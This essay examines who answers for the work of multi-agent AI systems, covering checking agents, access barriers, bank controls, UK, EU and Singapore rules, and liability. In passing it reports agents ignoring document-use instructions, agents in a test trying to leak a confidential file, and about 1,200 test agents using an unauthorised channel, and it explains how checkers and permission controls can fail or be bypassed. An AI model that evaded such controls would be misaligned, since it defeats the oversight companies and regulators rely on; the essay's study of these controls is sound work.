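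The insurer Allianz makes one person responsible for the combined result of several agents. Its Project Nemo handles claims in Australia for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. According to Emerj, which publishes case studies of AI in business, one agent calculates the payout and another summarises all the agents' decisions and reasoning. The agents finish in under five minutes, and a claims professional then reads the summary and decides whether to pay. In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the project's executive Maria Janssen says that "ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional" and that payout decisions are never automated. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that claims under 500 Australian dollars now take less than a day instead of about seven.

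The claims professional can refuse a payment but relies on an agent's summary to decide. If that agent tends to miss the same errors as the agent that calculated the payout, its summary may make a wrong figure look reasonable. The professional's responsibility for a claim also doesn't extend to the whole process. If the payout agent deducted the wrong amount from every claim, dozens of professionals might each see a few slightly odd figures, and none of them would necessarily have the authority to change the agent. Another Allianz business, German pet insurance, processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, though customers could still reach a person. Because nobody approves those claims individually, it is even more important that someone is responsible for the process.

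An owner of the retailer's whole process, from forecast to sale, would have had a clear duty to test the three agents together and could have required the pricing agent to wait until the inventory agent had placed its order. As with the refunds manager, this works only if the owner can overrule the departments on matters that affect the whole process. Someone outside the process still has to approve large purchases, and the department heads should continue to answer for their own agents.

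Some companies can create a common owner by merging departments. UNLEASH's *Why Moderna merged HR and IT* (2025) describes how the drug maker put both functions under one executive, Tracey Franklin, and her official Moderna biography, *Tracey Franklin*, confirms that she leads both. At a company with this structure, the owners of the agents that process new staff and open their accounts would report to the same person. The payroll agent would still belong to finance. An executive in charge of HR and IT for thousands of people could settle a dispute between the two departments, but is unlikely to read the agents' messages and would still need to appoint someone closer to the work.

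Neither arrangement gives the shared model an owner, because the same model may run agents in many processes. Someone at company level has to keep a list of which agents use it and which of those agents check each other. When the model's maker releases an update, that person can have the process owners repeat their joint tests before any department switches to it.

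## A writing system in which agents cannot see the same information

A company can make a checking agent less likely to repeat another agent's mistakes by running it on a different model or by limiting what it sees. William Waites of the University of Southampton tried the second approach in the Perseverance Composition Engine, a system of seven agents that writes documents from source material. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that human institutions separate duties and have people review each other's work instead of relying on every member being trustworthy. Waites thinks multi-agent systems can get reliable results from unreliable agents in the same way.

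### What each agent does and may see

| Agent | Job | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Concierge** | Turns the user's request into a detailed task | The user's messages and the documents |
| **Commutator** | Decides which agent works next | The task and the document catalogue |
| **Curator** | Organises and labels documents | All documents |
| **Composer** | Writes and revises the draft | The task, the sources and all feedback |
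| **Corroborator** | Checks factual claims against the sources | The task, the sources and the draft |
| **Critic** | Judges the argument and the writing | The task and the draft, but not the sources |
| **Compressor** | Shortens long message histories | The messages |

The Corroborator labels a draft "fabricated" if it contains even one unsupported claim, and "substantiated" otherwise. Fabricated drafts go back to the Composer with an explanation, while substantiated drafts go to the Critic, which scores from 0 to 100 how likely a reputable journal would be to accept them. The Composer revises until the score reaches a pass mark, usually 85. The system separates duties, since no agent approves its own work.

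Waites hides the sources from the Critic because a reviewer who knows the evidence may not notice gaps in the argument. If a draft says that a policy failed but doesn't explain why, a reviewer who has read the report behind it may supply the reason from memory and not notice that other readers can't.

### Blocking access instead of giving instructions

Each document has a label that determines which agents may open it, and agents can reach documents only through functions the system gives them. The Critic has no function for listing the sources, so it can't open them, whatever its instructions are.

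In an epilogue to a draft of 1 February 2026, Waites explains that the idea came from an early prototype that wrote job applications. Its agents were told to use only certain documents but could see the others. They often ignored the instructions, however strongly Waites worded them, so Waites used the software to block their access to the other documents.

Instructions sometimes work better than this. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested agents that could score higher by passing a confidential file to another organisation without permission. Agents committed no violations in 384 runs with a detailed written rule and none in 384 runs with a software block, but they tried to break the rule in 51 of the runs with the block. The block stopped those attempts, so a company that uses one doesn't have to trust its next model to obey.

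Waites contrasts human reviewers, who can break rules about what they may look at, with agents, which cannot. The contrast holds only if the barrier has no gaps. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents in Waites's system mostly read and write documents, so they have far fewer ways around a barrier.

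### One document through five rounds

In one project, the task was to summarise a literature review, including its main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks. The only source was the raw transcript of a partly failed Google Scholar search, which contained titles, names and snippets, so it was impossible to write an honest summary.

1. The Composer invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator rejected the draft as fabricated.
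2. The Composer acknowledged that the source didn't fit the task and asked for clarification. The Corroborator again returned "fabricated".
3. The Composer listed the papers as a bibliography. The Corroborator passed this, but the Critic scored it 28 because the task had asked for more than a list.
4. The Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave it 85.
5. The Composer added ways to prevent the problem in future, and the score rose to 92.

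This is a good outcome because the user learned that the task was impossible instead of receiving an invented summary. The two checks also complemented each other, since the Critic couldn't see the transcript and depended on the Corroborator to confirm that the source was inadequate.

Waites attributes the refusal to the structure and writes that nobody had instructed the agents to behave this way. But the Composer's instructions forbid fabrication, and all the agents are told to admit uncertainty rather than make things up. The agents had also read about institutional design while helping to write the article, and the Critic praised the refusal in terms of institutional design. Waites cites an earlier refusal by an agent without such material, but the February draft indicates that the task was to revise part of the same article's section explaining the system through organisation theory.

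### How often the checking agent rejected drafts

The article's introduction mentions 474 completed projects, but its results list 327 completed, 86 failed, 60 abandoned and one still running. Most were small tasks, such as drafting one section of an article. A completed project cost $0.29 on average.

The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and labelled 381 of them fabricated, which is the reported 52%. Successive drafts of the same text count as separate documents. The documents came from the 167 projects with recorded verdicts, and 120 of those projects (72%) had at least one document labelled fabricated.

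Nobody checked the verdicts independently. Waites acknowledges that there was no expert panel but argues that the nearly even split between the two labels shows genuine quality control. It doesn't, because tossing a coin would also give a nearly even split. If a share $\pi$ of drafts is flawed, and the checker rejects a share $s$ of the flawed drafts and a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

$$\text{share rejected} = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

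Very different checkers can therefore reject 52 drafts out of 100:

| | Excellent checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed drafts** | 40 | 80 |
| **Flawed drafts rejected** | 40 | 48 |
| **Sound drafts rejected** | 12 | 4 |
| **Flawed drafts passed** | 0 | 32 |

Two thirds of the 48 drafts that the poor checker passes are flawed.

The Corroborator made at least one mistake, because it approved two contradictory claims in the project about the earlier refusal. It first approved a statement that the Concierge remembers a conversation within a session. Four rounds later, it approved a document that said the code showed no such memory.

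The evidence of improvement has similar problems. In 98 projects with scored revisions, scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts. The article's headline figure of 79% is the average percentage rise, which low starting scores inflate. A rise from 28 to 92, for example, counts as 229%. The Critic gave all the scores, and revision stopped once a draft passed, so the last score would tend to be higher than the first even if scores varied only by chance.

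The system was also not compared with a version without the separation. Waites proposes testing it against a single agent that does everything, and against agents that have instructions about what to read but no barriers to reading the rest. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a method that would help with these comparisons. It keeps an agent's work fixed and changes only how much of it the checker sees, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the checker's information.

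### Why Barings needed a separate back office

Banks have used separation of duties for much longer. The front office makes trades, and the back office confirms and records them. If different people run the two offices, a trader can't easily hide a loss.

Barings, a British bank, failed to separate the dealing desk from the back office in Singapore. According to IIA Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, the trader Nick Leeson ran both, so he could falsify the reports. Nobody in London knew about his losses, which exceeded £200 million by the end of 1994, according to The Independent's account of the official inquiry. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) records that administrators took over in February 1995, after the losses came to light.

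A clerk in Leeson's back office who noticed a false entry would have had to report it to Leeson, who was responsible for it, or to someone above him. A checker should therefore report to someone outside the reporting line of the person being checked. The Basel Committee's *The internal audit function in banks* (2012), which gives guidance to bank supervisors, calls for internal auditors to have authority, independence and access to the board. Guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, add that auditors should be able to discuss their findings directly with the board.

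But independence alone isn't enough. The government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995) noted that an auditor had called the Singapore subsidiary's controls satisfactory, which was hard to reconcile with the lack of separation there.

### Doing the work and checking it

A company can use agents that mirror its departments to do work and an agent that cuts across them to check it, while still giving each agent a single owner. In the refund example, each department head could own an agent that carries out that department's step. The head of internal audit could own another agent that reads all four departments' claims, payments and emails, and could report its findings to the board.

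This agent might notice that a refund email went to a different address from the one on the claim form, a mismatch that an auditor checking one department at a time could easily miss.

Waites's system gives the agents access to different information, but they all work for the same person, who sets the task, supplies the sources and settles disputes. Törnberg goes further, recommending that reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that each reviewer's judgement be recorded before that reviewer sees the others'.

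### What it takes to get reliable results from unreliable agents

Structure can help because a checker can catch mistakes that the writer missed. How much it helps depends on whether the checker has different information from the writer, makes different mistakes and can stop the work.

*PACE* (2026) explains that agents can't add information by talking to each other unless they have different evidence. In its example, five agents choose among four candidates. Each agent sees the same four criteria, which favour a weaker candidate, and only two of the six that favour the best one. Every agent working alone picks the weaker candidate, but their combined evidence favours the best one by 38 points to 32.

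In Waites's system, the Corroborator sees no source that the Composer can't see, and the Critic sees less than either, unless the user reserves a document for it. Separating the agents can therefore help only by giving the checkers a narrower job or by keeping the Composer's assumptions from influencing them.

There is some evidence that reviews improve when the reviewer sees only the finished text, but the benefit looks small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review documents and programs with planted errors. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session with only the finished text scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the text. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to distinguish the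 two. The fresh-session reviews found only 27% of the planted errors.

A fresh session also doesn't stop a model from repeating a mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answered questions about medical images and then checked answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. When a model answered again without seeing its original wrong answer, it repeated the error 79% of the time.

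Using different models helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models and measured what a checker adds as

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Checkers from a different model family brought larger gains than models checking their own work. Waites used only Claude 4.5 models. But even models from different companies share many errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which makes their remaining errors harder to catch.

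A checker also needs the authority to stop the work. The Corroborator has it, because a draft it rejects can't reach the Critic. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by having AI agents propose checks and review evidence while an ordinary program computes the verdict, so no agent can approve the work.

But a checker that makes mistakes becomes less protective if the writer can keep trying. Suppose it misses a flawed draft with probability $m$, and its misses are independent. If the writer submits $k$ flawed drafts, the probability that at least one gets through is

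$$1-(1-m)^k$$

With $m = 0.2$ and four drafts, this is 59%. Useful feedback should reduce the number of flawed drafts, but it did little to reduce them in Jin and colleagues' experiment. After five rounds of checking and revision, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval.

### What the separation costs

A checker without the right context may reject sound work. Six projects in a row failed when Waites's system tried to describe how it keeps records of past work. Some drafts claimed features that didn't exist. But Waites writes in the February draft that the features at issue were real, and that the system's behaviour contained evidence of them that the checking agent couldn't recognise. The system needed three more projects to produce a description that the agent would accept.

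Stricter instructions can have the same effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on finding missing steps in written reasoning. With one set of instructions, the models caught 79% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. With instructions that focused on omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound reasoning. For refunds, so many false flags could leave many customers waiting for money the shop already owes them.

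Some writers object that boundaries between agents discard useful information. This objection is stronger for agents that do the work than for agents that check it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested pairs of agents on command-line tasks. Pairs that shared a record of their findings worked about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a single agent. Pairs that could only message each other were hardly faster than a single agent, and accuracy fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-6 Astra. A company could therefore let its working agents share information freely and limit only what the checking agent sees.

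### Who answers when the checking agent is wrong

Waites takes "full moral and ethical responsibility" for the system and the research. The system wrote the article, including the evaluation of its own performance, but Waites directed the work and corrected errors. When the agents couldn't agree on what had happened in the six failed projects, Waites overruled the Critic and accepted the Composer's version. The article also contains a note to the Corroborator that it need not object to some technical details because the human author vouches for them.

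One person commissioned the work, controlled the checks and could overrule them. This arrangement makes accountability clear and is reasonable for a researcher writing an article, but a payments department that used it would have no separation of duties, however carefully it limited what each agent could see.

If the shop's checking agent passes a wrong refund, the head of payment should still answer for the refund, and the head of internal audit should answer for the missed error. Otherwise the head of payment could use the check as an excuse. If the agent blocks a correct refund, someone has to be able to release it. The finance director could do this and record the reason each time. The head of payment shouldn't have this power, because they could then overrule any check on their own department's work. If the finance director releases blocked refunds every day, the recorded reasons will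 help the company work out whether the check is too strict or the director is approving refunds too easily.

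## Laws that require a responsible person or firm

A company can usually choose who answers for an agent's mistakes, but some rules restrict or guide that choice. The UK makes financial firms name managers responsible for areas of their business. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. None of the three requires every agent to have one person who answers for it.

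| | Binding? | Who answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK managers regime** | Yes, for financial firms | The firm, and named managers for their areas | In force |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Yes | The companies that build and use the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Singapore's framework** | No | The organisation, and the people it chooses | Version 1.5, published in May 2026 |

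They can be compared using a hypothetical bank where one agent decides on loan applications and arranges payment breaks for borrowers in difficulty. The head of lending is responsible for loans and the head of collections for payment breaks. The head of collections tells the agent to note why each borrower needs a break, and the head of lending tells it to consider everything the bank knows about an applicant. A borrower mentions an illness, gets a break and later repays in full. A year later, the agent refuses the same person a new loan because of the illness. Neither manager wanted this or had realised that the notes would affect lending.

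### Named managers in UK financial firms

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis, according to the Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority enforce it.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they are responsible for managing. Banks and other large firms also keep a responsibilities map, a single document showing how these responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. The map should leave no gaps in responsibility. These documents let a regulator find the manager responsible for an area without first working out who did what.

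Being responsible for an area doesn't make a manager liable for everything that goes wrong in it. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the regulator has to show three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

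The law firm Addleshaw Goddard discusses how hard this "reasonable steps" test is to apply to AI. The consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that managers have never had to do all the work in their areas themselves. A manager can therefore delegate work to an agent, much as they would to a team, but must still set the agent up sensibly and supervise it.

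At the invented bank, the regulator would know which two managers to question, but the third step would be difficult. The head of lending told the agent to use every record without first finding out what they contained, which looks careless. The head of collections could say that nobody had mentioned lending. The bank quite possibly broke a rule without either manager failing the test. The responsibilities map may not help much, because it shows managers and reporting lines but not which information one area takes from another.

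The bank might want the two managers to share responsibility for the agent, but the regime makes this awkward for some duties. Firms must assign certain duties, called prescribed responsibilities, to senior managers, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the FCA's 2026 guidance describes only "limited circumstances" in which two managers may split one. The regime also has no special role for a manager of AI. The bank could put the agent under its chief operations officer, who typically looks after technology but may know little about lending or illness.

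### What the UK regulators have said about AI

The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and doesn't plan extra ones. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. According to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), the committee also asked for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance regulators expect from senior managers.

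Later in 2026 the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, concluded that the existing framework was a strong foundation. But Freshfields (2026) notes that the review expects the managers regime, among others, to come under increasing pressure as AI systems start to act for firms. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the regime will stay as it is, with clarification likely on how it applies to autonomous AI.

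On 19 October the FCA published guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports its main message, that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. The invented loan agent would be a good example. Managers can therefore be fairly sure that they will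 have to answer for agents in their area, but much less sure how much checking is enough.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company, SABIS, which relied on dozens of suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the outsourcing properly. Among other things, TSB had accepted SABIS's assurance that it was ready without finding out enough about the basis for it.

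The chain of suppliers resembles a chain of AI agents, although the case involved none. A manager who accepts a coordinator agent's report that everything is in order, without asking what the other agents checked, could face the same criticism. Before Abarca's fine, the two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

### Builders, users and overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its work. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both.

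The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. The loan agent would normally count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

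The Act requires the overseer to have enough power to intervene, but its fines for breaking these duties fall on the company. Under the UK regime, the named manager can be fined but may have little direct involvement in running the system. A European bank could satisfy the Act with an overseer who would never have to explain the bank's lending to a regulator.

The Act also doesn't require overseers to match business areas. Our bank could appoint one person for the whole agent, or one each from lending and collections. Someone from lending might not know that the notes on illness exist, which would make it hard to call them competent to oversee this agent. An overseer who can reverse a loan refusal may also have no authority over what the head of collections tells the agent to write down, in which case the same mistake will recur.

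None of this is compulsory yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the loan agent (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Other laws still apply, including the EU's data protection rules, which often entitle people to have a human reconsider a fully automated decision.

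### Singapore's advice on dividing responsibility

Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026 as guidance, with the message that humans are ultimately accountable, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies are not legally required to follow it. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes case studies from companies.

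It suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may see. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams protect them, and users must use them responsibly and report problems. The division follows the stages of an agent's life cycle rather than the departments it works in.

PwC Singapore, for example, has three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for using the system responsibly and ensuring that humans oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and maintains the agents, and the people who use a draft check and approve it. This makes it fairly clear whom to ask about a bad report, depending on whether the cause was poor use of the system, a fault in the agents or a careless review.

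The framework is looser about individual agents. It recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". An agent tied to a department has no particular person to answer for it, and one tied to another agent has such a person only if somebody can trace the chain up to a human.

Its advice on permissions is more useful for an agent that crosses two areas. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should record what they delegate. If the head of lending can't read the collections notes, they can't let the agent read them for lending decisions. They would have to ask the head of collections, who might well object to using notes about illness this way. The bank would then discover the hidden dependency before it did any harm. The rule wouldn't help at a bank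 where the head of lending can already read everything.

Two of the case studies describe agents that work across departments. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll, from calculating salaries to paying them. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a digital authorisation that limits which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and how much it can transfer in total. Special hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The work involves both human resources and finance, but one named person sets the limits and can enforce them. The case study doesn't mention a separate approval from finance, which a larger company would probably want.

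Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, goes much further. Its 26 internal agents work across almost all of the company and have access to as much information as possible. If the engineers plan an upgrade during a marketing campaign, the agents can warn them. A cross-cutting design should bring this advantage, but the account doesn't explain who would answer for a bad decision that drew on several teams' information. Elsewhere, the framework recommends the opposite approach to limit risk, with agents that follow functional boundaries, such as one for the IT helpdesk and another for human resources.

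### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson (not the James D. Thompson who studied interdependent tasks) wrote about the problem of many hands among government officials. Bovens also describes this problem.

Thompson objected that blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person could have known or done, and that blaming the whole organisation lets individuals off. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's actions or failures to act contributed to the result and, if so, whether that person had a good excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault or a lack of any real choice.

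Both managers contributed to the loan's refusal, and both have at least a partial excuse, because neither foresaw how their instructions would combine.

As with the refunds manager, naming an owner in advance avoids much of the difficulty. If the bank makes the head of lending the owner of the whole agent, the regulator doesn't have to start by sorting out the instructions, and the owner has a good reason to find out what the agent reads before anyone complains.

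### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. She compared them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

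One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that it had closed. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although they were relying on a misleading panel that someone else had designed.

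The head of lending could end up in the same position if the bank made them the owner of the whole agent while the head of collections still wrote half of its instructions and an outside company could update its model at any time. The bank would have solved the problem of many hands only on paper. It would have chosen in advance who takes the blame, and everyone else who shapes the agent would have less reason to be careful.

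According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some financial firms have similarly objected that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI in their areas.

The regulator has a strong point if the manager can refuse to use an agent they don't understand, because a manager who could have refused is hardly being blamed for something outside their control. But if the board has already bought the system for the whole bank, the manager has only a nominal choice. The "reasonable steps" test gives some protection here, since it depends on what someone in that position could be expected to do. It protects managers only from the regulator, so an employer can still dismiss a manager who passes it.

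People lower down usually have even less control. A clerk who must approve 2,000 agent decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, even with no breaks. The Singapore framework recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving everything, or that the agent is very good. A company could tell the difference by adding some known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

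It can also ask people to approve less. Dayos, whose agent handles its IT requests, sorts them by how much damage a mistake could do and whether it can be reversed. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, a qualified engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The engineers therefore concentrate on a smaller number of cases that they are qualified to judge.

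The 2025 American court case *Johnson v. Dunn* shows that it is sometimes fair to blame the person who signed. Lawyers defending a former Alabama prison official filed documents with citations that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had added the citations without checking them, and neither the lawyer who drafted the filings nor the one who led the team checked them either. The judge sanctioned all three lawyers but not their firm. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, these lawyers had control over the outcome, because any of them could have looked up the citations in a few minutes.

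### Liability along a chain of agents

These rules mostly cover a firm's duties to a regulator. A person who has lost money also wants compensation, which gets complicated when the agents belong to different companies.

Suppose a travel company's agent asks a second company's agent to plan a trip and a third company's agent to book the hotel. The planning agent writes 3 April as "3/4", and the booking agent reads it as 4 March. Each agent used a normal date format, but the customer loses £1,000 on a room they can't use.

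In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability law isn't ready for such cases because it assumes one identifiable system that a human authorised. A coordinator agent may choose the other agents while it works, so no human picked the combination. Product liability law has rules for faulty components, but they assume the assembler knew which components it was using. A court could instead divide the blame among the companies, but it would need to know what each agent received and passed on, and agents often don't keep such records across company boundaries. Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require a record of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent and clear rules for dividing liability.

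Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan notes, the law doesn't settle which of several companies is liable, and each can still argue that another company's agent was at fault.

The law can make a travel company pay a customer when a trip it sold goes wrong, and leave the company to recover the money from its suppliers, so that the customer doesn't have to find out who was at fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the customer never needed to find out who had built the chatbot.

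Joint and several liability, one of the options Srinivasan mentions, works in a similar way for several companies at once. Suppose a court finds the travel company 20% responsible and the other two 40% each, and the booking company has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the customer gets £600. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full £1,000 from the travel company, which then has to pursue the others. The rules differ from place to place, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that the law on such questions isn't uniform even within the United States.

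The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will move in this direction for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the traveller or the refused borrower. It also applies mainly to makers and sellers of products, not to a company that only uses an agent.

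The reply is therefore right about the victim, as long as the deploying company is liable and can pay. It is less convincing about everyone else. A travel company that can't prove which supplier caused the mistake may have to bear the whole loss, and the supplier then has little reason to fix its agent. Large companies may be able to solve this with contracts, but a small company that uses a big supplier's agent on standard terms probably can't.

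An ongoing American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, may help settle how far suppliers are liable. A job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older people, among others, at many employers. In 2024 the court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, because they had handed over part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court let older applicants bring a collective claim. The rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but they suggest that responsibility for the result doesn't always fall on a supplier's customers alone.

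Compensation is simpler within a single company. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a borrower, the bank is liable whichever manager gave the bad instruction, so the borrower needn't be worse off because the agent works in two managers' areas. But paying compensation doesn't change the agent's instructions, so the agent could refuse the next borrower for the same reason.

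## Proposals to fix the record of responsibility and let the structure of work change

The UK regime can name a manager for each area because those areas rarely change. Teams of agents can change with every task, and Dochkina's agents made up their own roles. Several recent proposals therefore separate the structure of work from the record of responsibility, which an organisation chart combines. Agents may form teams, divide the work and disband as the task requires, while a more stable layer records who authorised what and who answers for it.

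If these proposals work, a company wouldn't have to settle on one way to divide its agents' work. The same agent could work across three departments on Monday and within one on Tuesday, and the company could still trace every action to the person responsible for it.

### Four layers and four stores

The most detailed proposal comes from an independent researcher. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, divides an organisation of agents into four layers:

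- **Persistent layer:** lasting records, and a pool of specialist agents that stay inactive until a task needs them.
- **Coordination layer:** the limits on what each agent may see and do.
- **Runtime layer:** a temporary team for each task. An ordinary program, not an agent, puts the team together according to how the parts of the task depend on each other.
- **Human layer:** a control panel where people start tasks, inspect them and stop them.

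An agent gets its powers through a lease, which covers one task and has a budget and an expiry time. The lease sets what the agent can read, which tools it can use and what it may decide, such as whether to approve another agent's work. The agent can pass some of these powers to a helper, but never more than it has itself.

Software outside the AI model checks every change that an agent proposes:

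$$\text{valid} = \text{correct format} \land \text{active lease} \land \text{authorised} \land \text{preconditions met}$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", so all four conditions must hold. An agent whose lease has expired can't pay a refund, even if it has an excellent argument for paying it.

The records go into four stores, each with its own rule about who may write to it.

| Store | What it holds | Who may change it |
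|---|---|---|
| **Runtime** | Work in progress | The agents doing the work |
| **Log** | Accepted actions, decisions and uses of authority | Only the software, which adds entries; no agent can edit or delete them |
| **Artifacts** | Approved files and results | A reviewing agent must approve each addition |
| **Knowledge** | Reviewed methods and lessons from incidents | Only approved proposals |

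A log entry records the agent, the task, the lease, the time, the type of event and the version of the policy in force. It also includes pointers to evidence and hashes of the input and output files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which anyone can use later to check whether the file has changed. The company also has to keep copies of the files, because a hash can't restore a lost one.

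Zhu also separates duties among the agents. Operating agents do the work and see little beyond it. Reviewing agents can approve changes, but they see a case only when the software opens it for them. Supervising agents can inspect almost everything and halt a task, but they can't decide what should replace it. Only a person can shut down the whole organisation. The control panel keeps its own copy of the active leases, so the shutdown works even if the main records fail.

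It is less clear when a person has to approve something. One passage requires a human to be one of the two approvers of any major change. Another lets a second reviewing agent or a fixed program give the second approval. A company that followed the second passage could make and fully log a change that is hard to reverse without any person having decided anything.

Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but gives no figures and makes no claim about performance. The design also assumes that every tool goes through the checking software. A shared password would defeat it, as would an unauthorised channel like the one OpenAI's agents found.

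One measure Zhu proposes for future tests is the share of important changes that have a valid lease and evidence. A company could score 100% and still not know who is responsible for any of those changes, because the fields Zhu lists for leases and log entries don't include a human owner. This omission may not matter if one person runs all the agents, but it does in a company with several departments.

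### Declared relationships and three rings

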